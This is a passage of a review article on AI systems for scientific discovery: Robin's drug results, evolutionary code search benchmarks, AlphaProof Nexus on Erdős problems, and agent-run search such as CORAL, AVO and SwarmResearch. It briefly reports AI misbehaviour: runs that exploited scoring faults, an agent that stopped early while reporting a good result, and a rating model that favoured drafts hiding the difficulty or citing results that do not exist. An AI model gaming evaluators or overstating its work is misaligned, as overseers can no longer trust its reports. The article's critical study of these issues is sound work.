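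Robin then suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 affects. Finch found that the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. That may matter because a related gene has a known role in macular degeneration. The researchers haven't shown that the pump contributes to the drug's effect, or ruled out that other drugs that increase phagocytosis also raise ABCA1 activity.

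For the second round, Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, but a human scientist who analysed the same data got a figure of 1.75.

Both analyses showed an improvement, but the first suggests a dramatic effect and the second a moderate one. The human analysis had one extra step, a correction for background light, which was too small to easily explain the gap. But flow cytometry also requires judgement, because the analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells and which from debris. Robin can run Finch ten times and look for a consensus, which averages out random differences between runs. However, if Finch tends to make the same questionable choice, all ten runs may agree on the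 wrong number.

The claim that ripasudil beats Y-27632 is also weak. The researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer treatment. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the team used particles made from *E. coli* bacteria because those were available. RPE cells recognise the fragments through specific receptors, so a drug that makes them swallow more bacterial particles may not increase their uptake of the fragments as much.

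Ghareeb and colleagues call Robin the first system to "autonomously discover and validate" a candidate treatment in this kind of loop. Elsewhere in the paper they say "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate. People chose the disease, turned Robin's outlines into detailed protocols, did the laboratory work, prepared the sequencing data and specified the kind of analysis Finch should run. Finch also relied heavily on prompts that specialists had written.

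Robin's own planning mattered less than its developers expected. In the version used for the experiments, the model could choose which agent to call next, but it almost always called them in the same order. The developers therefore switched to a short script that calls the agents in a fixed order, which was more stable, and the model still supplied the ideas.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine described "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step" in a *Nature* commentary on Robin and Co-Scientist, as quoted by Clinical Laboratory International. That description fits Robin better than Co-Scientist, but even with Robin, people did all the physical work.

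### How new were the ideas?

Critics have objected that both systems mostly rediscovered what was already in the literature. They objected most sharply to the bacterial result, because the Imperial group had shown in a 2023 paper that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and had included that paper in the material for Co-Scientist. For a reader who knows this and is asking how the elements reach new species, tails from other phages are a natural guess.

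Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published, but separately, and that Co-Scientist had put them together. The history partly supports him. His group had also read its own paper, but had assumed that the elements could use only tails from phages in the same cell, until experiments showed otherwise. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it didn't share that assumption. That would still be useful to a laboratory, even if the reasoning was less impressive than it first appeared.

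The liver result has a weaker claim to novelty. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite earlier studies in which it made the cells that cause scarring less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that researchers already knew drugs of this type to be antifibrotic. The new contribution is the evidence from human tissue, which the laboratory produced.

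Robin's proposal to treat dry macular degeneration with ripasudil was partly new. Earlier studies had shown that Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, restores phagocytosis in retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells, and one of the papers Robin found reported this in poorly performing cells from human donors. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, in which new blood vessels grow. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. Going from Y-27632 to ripasudil was then a small step, since ripasudil also blocks ROCK and was already in use as an eye medicine.

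The developers' best defence is that small steps like these often go untaken for years. Researchers understood by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on its target. The same action lets it protect hearing, but it took another ten years and a large screening experiment for anyone to notice. Ketamine's use against depression came 22 years after the first hints. If many treatments could be found by connecting papers that no single person has read together, a system that reads thousands of papers and makes unoriginal connections could be very valuable. It would need to rank those connections well, because the literature suggests far more of them than laboratories can test, and most will be wrong.

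### Tests by other laboratories

None of these experiments was independent of the developers. Google employees co-wrote the liver study, the Imperial researchers worked with Google on theirs, and FutureHouse tested Robin itself. The measurements may still be right, but the partners decided which questions to try and which results to write up.

By May 2026 Google DeepMind had worked with researchers from more than 100 institutions and was previewing a commercial version with the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories. In its announcement, the company listed plant immunity and antimicrobial resistance among the problems they had worked on, but did not report how many suggestions failed. It also opened applications for Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool based on Co-Scientist for individual researchers. Independent laboratories could use the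 tool to test both high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses, which would show whether the tournament picks better experiments.

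## How much does evolution add to repeated sampling?

Each model call costs more in evolutionary search than in repeated sampling because the prompts contain earlier programs. Evolutionary search also requires someone to design the database and the selection rule. To measure what evolution adds, researchers can turn it off, spend the same budget on independent attempts, and compare the best results.

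### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues ran this test on two of AlphaEvolve's tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices and solving the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. With evolution switched off, AlphaEvolve sent the model the same starting program every time. In a separate test, the team removed background information from the prompts. Each change made the results worse on both tasks for the same amount of computing.

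Three more changes each also made the results on matrix multiplication worse: using a single small model, no longer evolving the instructions in the prompts, and letting the model change only the formula that measures error rather than the whole program.

It's hard to tell from AlphaEvolve's comparison with repeated sampling how much evolution adds. The paper gives only curves, averaged over three runs, with no numerical results. The test also strongly favors evolution, because each attempt without it starts from the same program, so the model has to make all its improvements in one edit. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive edits for one of its matrix results. A stronger baseline would write a complete new program each time.

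### Two simple rivals on a $20 budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simpler alternatives to code evolution. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the problem from scratch up to 2,000 times. Sequential sampling starts with a batch of 20 programs written from scratch. For each program in the next batch, it randomly picks three programs that ran without errors and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten batches, it discards all the programs and starts again.

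Sequential sampling builds on earlier programs but picks them without favouring the better ones. The model receives their scores, though, so it may do some of the selecting itself.

AlphaEvolve is not open source, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI designed to need far fewer programs. To do this, ShinkaEvolve balances promising parent programs against less-explored ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones, and learns which of several models to call. A typical run on the 26-circle problem produces 150 programs and costs about $12.

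Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem and the same prompts, with very little expert advice. The two simple methods used only the strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while ShinkaEvolve could also call two cheaper ones. The researchers changed some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive at its defaults. Two of the three researchers had worked at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and one of its developers helped with ShinkaEvolve's runs, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

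The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve's own results are in the table for reference, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
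| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower is better) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
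| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling, which builds on earlier programs without selecting the best ones, beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Repeated sampling, which starts from scratch every time, won on two, tied on the same two and lost on five. So sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, while repeated sampling usually did worse.

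Each ShinkaEvolve result comes from a single run, which is a weak basis for a ranking. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three other evolutionary programs 40 times each on several tasks. One was the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this task, AdaEvolve had the best average result for a single run, but EvoX had the best result out of 40 runs.

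Results in competitions were similar. With 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition, sequential sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary program called AIDE on six of ten machine learning competitions, and repeated sampling did so on two. The simple methods needed an extra step here, in which the model repaired its program until it ran, because first drafts almost always crashed. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests, but each method wrote only 50 programs per contest, which gives evolution little time to accumulate improvements.

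Gideoni and colleagues conclude that further progress could depend more on how people formulate the problem or write the prompt than on the search method.

### Why the kissing number is different

In 11 dimensions, none of the cheap methods came close to AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. OpenEvolve, running newer OpenAI models for 300 rounds, reached only 348. The methods also fell far short of the previous record of 592, set by mathematicians.

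On a $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve found fewer spheres than repeated sampling did. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often list the positions of the spheres directly instead of extending a known construction. That should have favoured ShinkaEvolve, because it improves its answer step by step.

AlphaEvolve's ablation shows that evolution contributed to its kissing number result. But AlphaEvolve had other advantages, including its budget and expert advice, and it usually passed the best construction so far on to each new program. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between 438 and 593 comes from evolution and how much from each of these other advantages.

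### The cost of an evolved program

Most comparisons give evolution and repeated sampling the same number of programs rather than the same amount of money. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. With GPT-5 mini, an evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent attempt between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolution therefore received about six times as much computing for the same number of programs.

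The researchers then compared three evolutionary systems with repeated sampling on five tasks, using equal token budgets and excluding results that exploited faults in the scoring. Evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including one in which the two methods were roughly level. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%. The researchers think that a good program for Heilbronn can keep improving over many edits, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit.

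A difference of 5% can still be large in mathematics. On circle packing, the two better evolutionary programs were ahead by 4%, or about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, which is roughly 50 times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record. A gap this size matters to a mathematician looking for a record, though a company that wants a good schedule for its servers may reasonably ignore it.

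The margins would probably grow with a larger budget. The last doubling of the number of independent attempts improved the best circle packing by 0.00% and no task by more than 3.63%. The comparison ended while evolution was still improving, because the researchers had only enough independent attempts to match about a fifth of their evolutionary runs. They therefore describe the margins as lower bounds.

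### Keeping only the best program

Evolutionary systems keep programs from one round to the next, favor the better ones, and try to preserve variety. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) retains the first two features and drops the third. Its method stores only the best program so far. In each round, it asks the model for up to 512 independent edits of that program and adopts the best edit if it scores at least as well as the current program.

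On circle packing, this method and the small open model gpt-oss-20b reached 2.635983, matching the best packing in Packomania's table to six decimal places. The run took 14 rounds, or about 7,000 replies, and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. Repeated sampling, which here meant independent edits of the starting program, did worse with the same number of replies. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, no repeated sampling run equalled the best run of the new method. On sums and differences of sets, the two methods did not differ significantly.

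Beck and colleagues then tried to improve the method on the Erdős problem. They added groups of top programs, deliberately dissimilar programs, separate populations and the output from running the code. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. With only three runs per method in the main experiments, they could easily have missed a small benefit.

This is surprising because a search that keeps only the leader can get stuck, as in the five-circle example. One likely reason this search didn't get stuck is that the model edits a program that searches for layouts. A single edit can make the program find a completely different layout, so the search doesn't have to improve one layout circle by circle.

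### What happens inside an evolutionary run

The EvoTrace dataset from Pelleriti and colleagues helps explain why evolution adds so little to repeated sampling. It was built from 121 runs of four evolutionary programs, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, across 16 mathematical and programming tasks and five models.

Much of the work was repetition. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier from the same chain of programs. The median gap between deletion and return was five rounds. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few rounds later, and then repeated the cycle. This repetition grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

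The most common type of edit was adjusting numbers. Edits that brought in a new software library, made the code faster or changed the basic approach were more likely to raise the score, but they were much rarer.

Conventional software can adjust a program's numbers more efficiently. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next. With only 24 evaluations each, the tuned programs matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In one Heilbronn run, evolution scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the run gave 0.886. On these tasks, the language model was useful mostly in the first part of the run, when it found a good structure for the program.

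Luck matters too. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and sent each one to a model ten more times. The replies almost never contained the same program, and the median reply scored 76% as high as the original. If a breakthrough depends partly on luck, it makes sense to sample many times from the same good prompt, as Beck and colleagues did.

The programming contests also show why small differences between systems can mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues checked 30 results on hidden tests not used during the search. For two of the four systems, the hidden score fell on at least 30% of problems even though the visible score had risen. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Gideoni and colleagues used the visible tests for their contest results, so some of the simple methods' eight wins out of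 ten might disappear on hidden tests.

### Evolution without a score

Evolution has much less information to guide it when searching for a mathematical proof than when searching for a circle packing. A proof is either complete and correct or it isn't, so a half-finished proof has no natural score.

Google DeepMind tried to get around this with AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on open problems. The user supplies a theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a temporary placeholder, so the model can outline a proof with several gaps and fill them in later. The proof is finished when it passes Lean's check with no gaps left.

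The team built four versions, or agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs:

| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| A, basic | Each prover edits its own draft, reads Lean's error messages and continues from its last draft |
| B, with AlphaProof | As A, but provers can ask AlphaProof, an earlier system trained to prove theorems, to fill gaps |
| C, with evolution | As A, but provers take drafts from a shared database and add new ones to it |
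| D, full system | Combines AlphaProof with evolution |

Agent A does more than repeated sampling, because each prover keeps its draft and leaves notes on what it has learned. But the provers share nothing with each other, and Agent A does not select among their drafts.

To choose between unfinished drafts, agents C and D use Elo ratings, as Co-Scientist does. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven drafts at a time by the clarity of the strategy, the plausibility of the remaining gaps and the originality of the approach. The system turns these rankings into ratings, keeps the 64 highest-rated drafts in play, and rescales their ratings to a number q between 0 and 1. It then favours drafts with a high value of

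q + 0.2√N / (v + 1)

where v is the number of times it has already picked that draft and N is the total number of picks among the 64. After 100 picks, a draft that no prover has tried gets a bonus of 2, which outweighs any difference in rating. A draft with 19 picks gets a bonus of only 0.1. New drafts in the top 64 therefore get a chance quickly, and the ratings matter more after that.

### Nine Erdős problems

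Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the Erdős problems available in a public collection of Lean statements, out of more than 1,200 in the main catalogue. The system solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 unsolved problems. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

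One of the nine, problem 125, concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large enough N. The proof shows that their share instead keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero as N grows, because some powers of 3 are very close to powers of 4.

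The team then ran all four agents on the nine solved problems and was surprised to find that the basic agent also solved all nine. The table shows how often each agent succeeded on four of these problems. Each figure comes from ten groups of ten provers, which worked independently in agents A and B and shared a database in C and D.

| Problem | A, basic | B, with AlphaProof | C, with evolution | D, full system |
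|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The full system was two to five times cheaper than the agents without evolution on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the rest. Evolution without AlphaProof did worse than the basic agent on all four problems in the table, so the advantage on problem 125 seems to come from combining evolution with AlphaProof.

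Ten groups per agent is a small sample. If the six successes of agents A and D on problem 125 were distributed at random among their 20 groups, the full system would get at least five of them 7% of the time. On problem 152, where the basic agent was ahead, the same calculation for the basic agent's lead gives 0.3%. The evidence that the full system is worse on problem 152 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better on problem 125, though both problems are among the most extreme of the nine.

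The ratings may have been a poor guide. When the researchers examined the highest-rated drafts from a sample of unsolved problems, they found that many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved statement that nearly restated the theorem. Others relied on supposedly published results that didn't exist. The rating model had been instructed to penalise drafts that left out the central idea, but it still gave drafts like these its highest ratings.

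The database seems to help only when several provers use it to coordinate. With a single prover, the full system did worse than the basic agent, which just continues from its own last draft.

The comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show which agent would solve more of the 353. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344. The full system solved problem 152 in only one of ten later attempts, which suggests that it was lucky the first time and probably missed other problems of similar difficulty. There may also be more problems like 125, which the basic agent would usually miss.

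Changing the model had a much clearer effect. With Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts at each. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The team chose the full system because simple loops had performed poorly even on competition problems when they planned the project. They credit the later improvement in simple loops to stronger models and to Lean's error messages.

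### When evolution is worth the cost

The value of evolution depends on how much of the solution the model can produce in one reply, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier five-step calculation, selection saved the most when the model was usually wrong.

Selection adds less when repeated sampling alone already gives good results. FunSearch needed selection because its model, Codey, was usually wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete numerical optimiser in one reply, and it reached 2.632 on circle packing by repeated sampling alone. The results of Oved and colleagues imply that the weaker GPT-5 mini reached only about 2.53, although its prompt and time limits may also have differed.

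Evolution still has an advantage over repeated sampling on harder problems. On the Heilbronn problem, building on earlier programs helped both in the token comparison and on the $20 budget, where sequential sampling scored 9% higher than repeated sampling. Problem 125 may be a similar case for proofs. As models improve, a single reply or a simple loop should solve more problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues expect that the full system's advantage on the hardest problems may shrink.

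The budget matters because repeated sampling stops producing new ideas sooner than evolution does. Gideoni and colleagues argue that their results probably hold for much larger budgets, and cite the success of AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent at hundreds of dollars per problem. But that agent carries its draft forward and uses error messages to improve it, so its success is much stronger evidence for their sequential method than for starting from scratch each time. It also cost more than the full system on two of the nine problems. For a hard problem and a large budget, the evidence best supports building on good earlier work, with much less evidence for elaborate ways of choosing which work to build on.

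## What changes when the model runs the search itself?

In AlphaEvolve, the model writes an edit in response to a prompt, and a fixed program does everything else. In early 2026, several groups gave most of that program's work to a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run code and sometimes search the web during one long session. People still supply the evaluator, but the agent chooses what to read, what to test, what to keep and what to try next. AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent, which revises its draft of a proof in response to error messages, already worked partly this way.

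### Two ways to run a search

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a search into four stages: retrieving earlier work, proposing a candidate, evaluating it and updating the memory. Both designs include all four stages but differ in which parts of the system control them.

| Stage | Fixed loop, such as AlphaEvolve | Search run by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | A rule draws a few earlier programs and puts them in the prompt | The agent opens whichever earlier programs, notes or manuals it wants |
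| Propose | The model writes one reply | The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the errors and edits again |
| Evaluate | The scaffold scores every candidate | The agent tests privately and chooses when to submit |
| Update | A rule stores the program and its score | The agent also writes notes on what worked and what failed |

If an edit to the circle-packing program contains a good idea and a typing error, the program crashes. In a fixed loop it scores 0 and uses up an evaluation, and the idea may never come up again. An agent can read the error message, correct the line and submit a working version. But an agent can also stop too early or repeat the same steps without making progress, whereas a fixed loop always starts another round until it hits its target or budget.

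### Karpathy's autoresearch

The simplest version is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which has three important files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and nobody changes it during the search. The second trains a small language model, and the agent edits it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person edits.

Each experiment trains the small model for exactly five minutes, then measures how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise undoes it. The five-minute limit allows about 100 experiments overnight. It also makes very different changes comparable, since a larger network may learn more from each example but get through fewer of them.

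Fortune (2026) reported that an agent Karpathy left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 experiments. The same 20 changes made training a larger model 11% faster, which suggests that they don't only work on the smaller model used in the experiments.

Much of this work is tuning numbers, which conventional software does well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, for 24 hours per run. When every method could change only a fixed list of settings, the conventional ones beat the language models. An agent that could edit the code caught up, but conventional methods found similarly good settings about four times faster. The language models tested were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Prior knowledge probably also matters more when trials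 are scarce. In *AgentHPOBench* (2026), where each method had only five tries after the starting program, agents did better overall.

The pattern also works outside model training. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent started from an almost empty program and built software that aligns text in Quran recitation data. On unseen data, this software was about ten times better than a program people had refined over months, and it replaced that program in production.

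### AutoEvolver: no evolutionary machinery

In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, could get on three problems that researchers commonly use to compare evolutionary systems. In this experiment, called AutoEvolver, they gave the agent a description of each problem, a crude starting program and an evaluator, but no selection rule or database of programs.

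| Problem | Claude Code | Best published score at the time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598844 | 2.63598308 (ThetaEvolve) | 16.6 hours |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.38086945 | 0.38087532 (TTT-Discover) | 30.8 hours |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5028628969 | 1.5028628983 (TTT-Discover) | 40.4 hours |

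The agent did better on all three problems, but only the Erdős result is a clear improvement. On the autocorrelation problem, the scores first differ in the ninth decimal place. On circle packing, the lead is 0.0000002 per circle, small enough to come from the rounding that an overlap check usually allows. Packomania still listed 2.635983 five months later. During the run, the agent itself noticed that one optimiser was getting falsely high scores from slightly invalid layouts, and corrected for it.

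The agent also needed help in the circle-packing run. It began with a ring of circles that scored 0.96, improved this to 2.50 and stopped, reporting a good result. The researchers told the agent that the record was 2.6359 and that they believed it could do better. It then tried new methods, searched the web and found a GitHub discussion in which someone had adjusted the centres and radii together. It rewrote its program to do the same, which raised the score to 2.619. Many rounds of small random changes then raised the score to its final value.

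On the Erdős problem, the agent searched for a step function, a function whose graph is made of flat segments. It stopped at 0.38087447 after several tests in which no small change helped. The researchers asked it to aim for larger improvements. It then tried functions with more steps, which gave it finer control over the shape, and its lead over the published record grew sevenfold. A fixed loop would have continued without being asked, but it might not have added steps.

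Left to itself, the agent rebuilt parts of an evolutionary system. It saved more than 110 promising solutions to the Erdős problem in a folder and sometimes ran five to ten strategies at once. But it kept poor track of what it was doing. It left nearly 60% of the notices about finished background jobs unread. On the autocorrelation problem, it ran the same standard optimiser more than 15 times, even though it concluded each time that the method didn't help.

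Liu and colleagues don't claim that a plain agent can replace purpose-built systems, which are easier to control and reproduce. Their agent had web access, which rival systems may have lacked, and they report one session per problem.

### Agents and fixed loops on equal terms

When a system is compared with published records, differences in the results may come from the model, budget or web access as well as the search method. Qu and colleagues removed some of these differences by running their agent system, CORAL, and three fixed loops on Opus 4.6, with no internet access and no extra running time for CORAL.

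A CORAL agent has folders for past attempts, notes and reusable tools. The scaffold also sends it reminders to write down what it has learned, to tidy its notes and, after several rounds without improvement, to reconsider its approach.

The tests covered six mathematical tasks and five from computer systems, with four runs of each. A single CORAL agent had the best average score, or tied for it, on all 11. On a task about scheduling database transactions, it scored 4,566, while the best fixed loop scored 3,984. On circle packing, the gap was much smaller, 2.6360 to 2.6320.

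The paper's headline figure is an improvement rate (the share of evaluations that beat the best score so far) 3 to 10 times higher than that of fixed loops. In the published results, the ratio to the best fixed loop on each task ranges from 1.3 to 6.3, with a median of 2.2.

Even that flatters the agent, because the rate leaves out its private tests. An agent that tries ten versions on its own and submits the best one counts as having made a single attempt. On the transaction task, agents had run their code locally before 61% of submissions. A high rate isn't necessarily a sign of a better search, either. Qu and colleagues also used an engineering test from Anthropic, in which the aim is to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible:

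| System | Cycles (lower is better) | Evaluations | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2,740 | 363 | 3% |
| One CORAL agent | 1,350 | 56 | 43% |
| Four CORAL agents | 1,103 | 596 | 9% |

The previous record was 1,363 cycles. The four agents had a much lower improvement rate than the single agent but produced by far the best program. They shared their folders, and two-thirds of their new records built on another agent's code. They also beat the best of four agents working separately, so the extra computing doesn't explain the whole gain. The notes mattered too. A single agent without notes or reusable tools produced a program that needed 1,601 cycles.

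These results depend on a model that works well as an agent. With the open model MiniMax M2.5, a single CORAL agent reached only 2.353 on circle packing, and four agents reached 2.539. Beck and colleagues' simple loop had matched the record with a small open model. The budgets and prompts differed, but a fixed loop can evidently match a record with a model that might do badly running the search itself.

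### NVIDIA's week-long run

Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a system from the chip company NVIDIA, searched for faster kernels (low-level programs) for graphics processors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, describe the change from a fixed loop as a change in one function. An evolutionary system produces each new program by sampling parents from the population P and then generating a variation:

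new program = Generate(Sample(P))

AVO replaces both steps with a single agent:

new program = Agent(P, K, f)

Here K is a library of hardware manuals and existing kernels, and f is the evaluator. The agent may read, edit and test many times before it produces one new program. The scaffold saves only programs that give correct results and are at least as fast as the best so far.

The main target was attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others. Engineers had spent months optimising it for NVIDIA's newest chips. In seven days, an agent running on Opus 4.6 explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The final version was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source implementation.

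The largest of the three gains the researchers examined closely came from removing a check. As the kernel works through a text, it sometimes has to rescale its running total. Version 19 checked each time whether this was necessary, which made parallel threads wait for one another. Version 20 always multiplies, by 1 if no rescaling is needed, and this made one type of attention 8.1% faster. Across 80 combinations of text length and batch size, most of which the evaluator had never used, the finished kernel beat NVIDIA's library on 68 and FlashAttention-4 on 74.

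Chen and colleagues then compared AVO with three fixed loops on three other kernels, giving AVO about 11 hours per task, the same as the slowest loop. AVO's kernels were about 31% faster than those of the best loop, K-Search. The comparison equalised time but not tokens, and an agent that reads manuals and fixes its own bugs may use many more tokens than a fixed loop.

The ablations show that AVO still needs a scaffold. When progress stalls for a long time, a monitor reviews the whole run and suggests new directions. On one kernel, removing the monitor raised the running time from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds, while removing the library of manuals raised it only to 18.8. The slowdown without the monitor is larger than AVO's 33% lead over K-Search on the same kernel. The two experiments ran for different lengths of time, but they suggest that without the monitor, the agent would have done worse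 than the best fixed loop. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that such research-specific scaffolds make it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the agent.

### Agents that settle too early

The monitor in AVO and the reminders in CORAL both address an agent's tendency to find one promising approach and then spend hours making small edits to it. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) suggest two causes in *SWARMRESEARCH*. The agent's context, the text it can see as it works, fills up with refinements of one idea, which makes it less likely to come up with a completely different one. The agent also edits a single program and undoes every change that lowers the score, so a new approach has to beat a polished one almost immediately.

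Sharing can make this worse. If four agents can see that one of them is ahead, the others may abandon their own approaches to work on the leader's.

SwarmResearch, released in July 2026, divides the work between a Shepherd agent and multiple Search agents. The Shepherd sees a summary of every attempt and starts new Search agents, each with its own copy of a program. Some are explorers, which begin with an empty context and look for new approaches. Others are optimisers, which inherit the full history of an earlier agent and refine its work. The Shepherd chooses which program each agent starts from, and may send an explorer back to the original. This recreates much of what FunSearch's islands did, but a model now allocates the effort.

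Virk and colleagues compared three systems, all using Opus 4.6, on 15 tasks. SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten tasks and tied on two. It beat EvoX, a loop in which a language model rewrites the selection rule, on twelve and tied on one. SwarmResearch's typical edit changed 3.2 times as many lines as CORAL's, which fits the idea that it was trying larger changes.

But each system ran only once per task, and single runs can mislead badly. EvoX scored 2.106 on circle packing here but averaged 2.632 in the CORAL paper with the same model. CORAL also did worse here on several tasks than in its own paper. It still beat EvoX on 11 of the 15 tasks, which is some independent support for agent-run search. However, CORAL had a budget of $50 per task, while EvoX used $23.50 on average.

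In a longer test, restarting from the original program led to a large gain. The task was to make a language model generate text faster without losing much accuracy. After about 12 hours, autoresearch had made generation 1.80 times as fast as with the basic method, CORAL 2.26 times and SwarmResearch 4.58 times. SwarmResearch's largest gain came from processing several texts at once. Its 23rd Search agent introduced this after restarting from the original program, when other agents had already developed different approaches in depth.

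However, existing software already processed texts together as standard, and SwarmResearch's program also lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 60.6%. The ideas that seemed new to the researchers all performed poorly. On five programming-contest tasks, SwarmResearch's ratings ranged from about 1,300 to 2,500, while the best human entries rated around 3,500. The Shepherd also needed detailed instructions, because with minimal prompting it too eventually put all its agents on the leading approach.

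### Teams of agents and quantum programs

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind used teams of agents to search for quantum programs. Ordinary computers can simulate only small or specially restricted quantum programs, so the researchers used Lean to evaluate the candidates instead of simply running them.

For each task, the researchers wrote a specification in Lean with gaps for the program, the amount of computation it uses and two proofs. One proof must show that the program meets the specification, and the other that it uses no more computation than claimed. A separate checker compares every submission with the original specification, so an agent can't pass by proving something easier.

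On most of the tasks, a program's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of T gates, and lower is better. T gates are operations that take a lot of resources to run on an error-corrected quantum computer. A program with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates scores 369,800.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | More than 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | More than 290 times |
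| How hydrogen fuel slows particles in nuclear fusion | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

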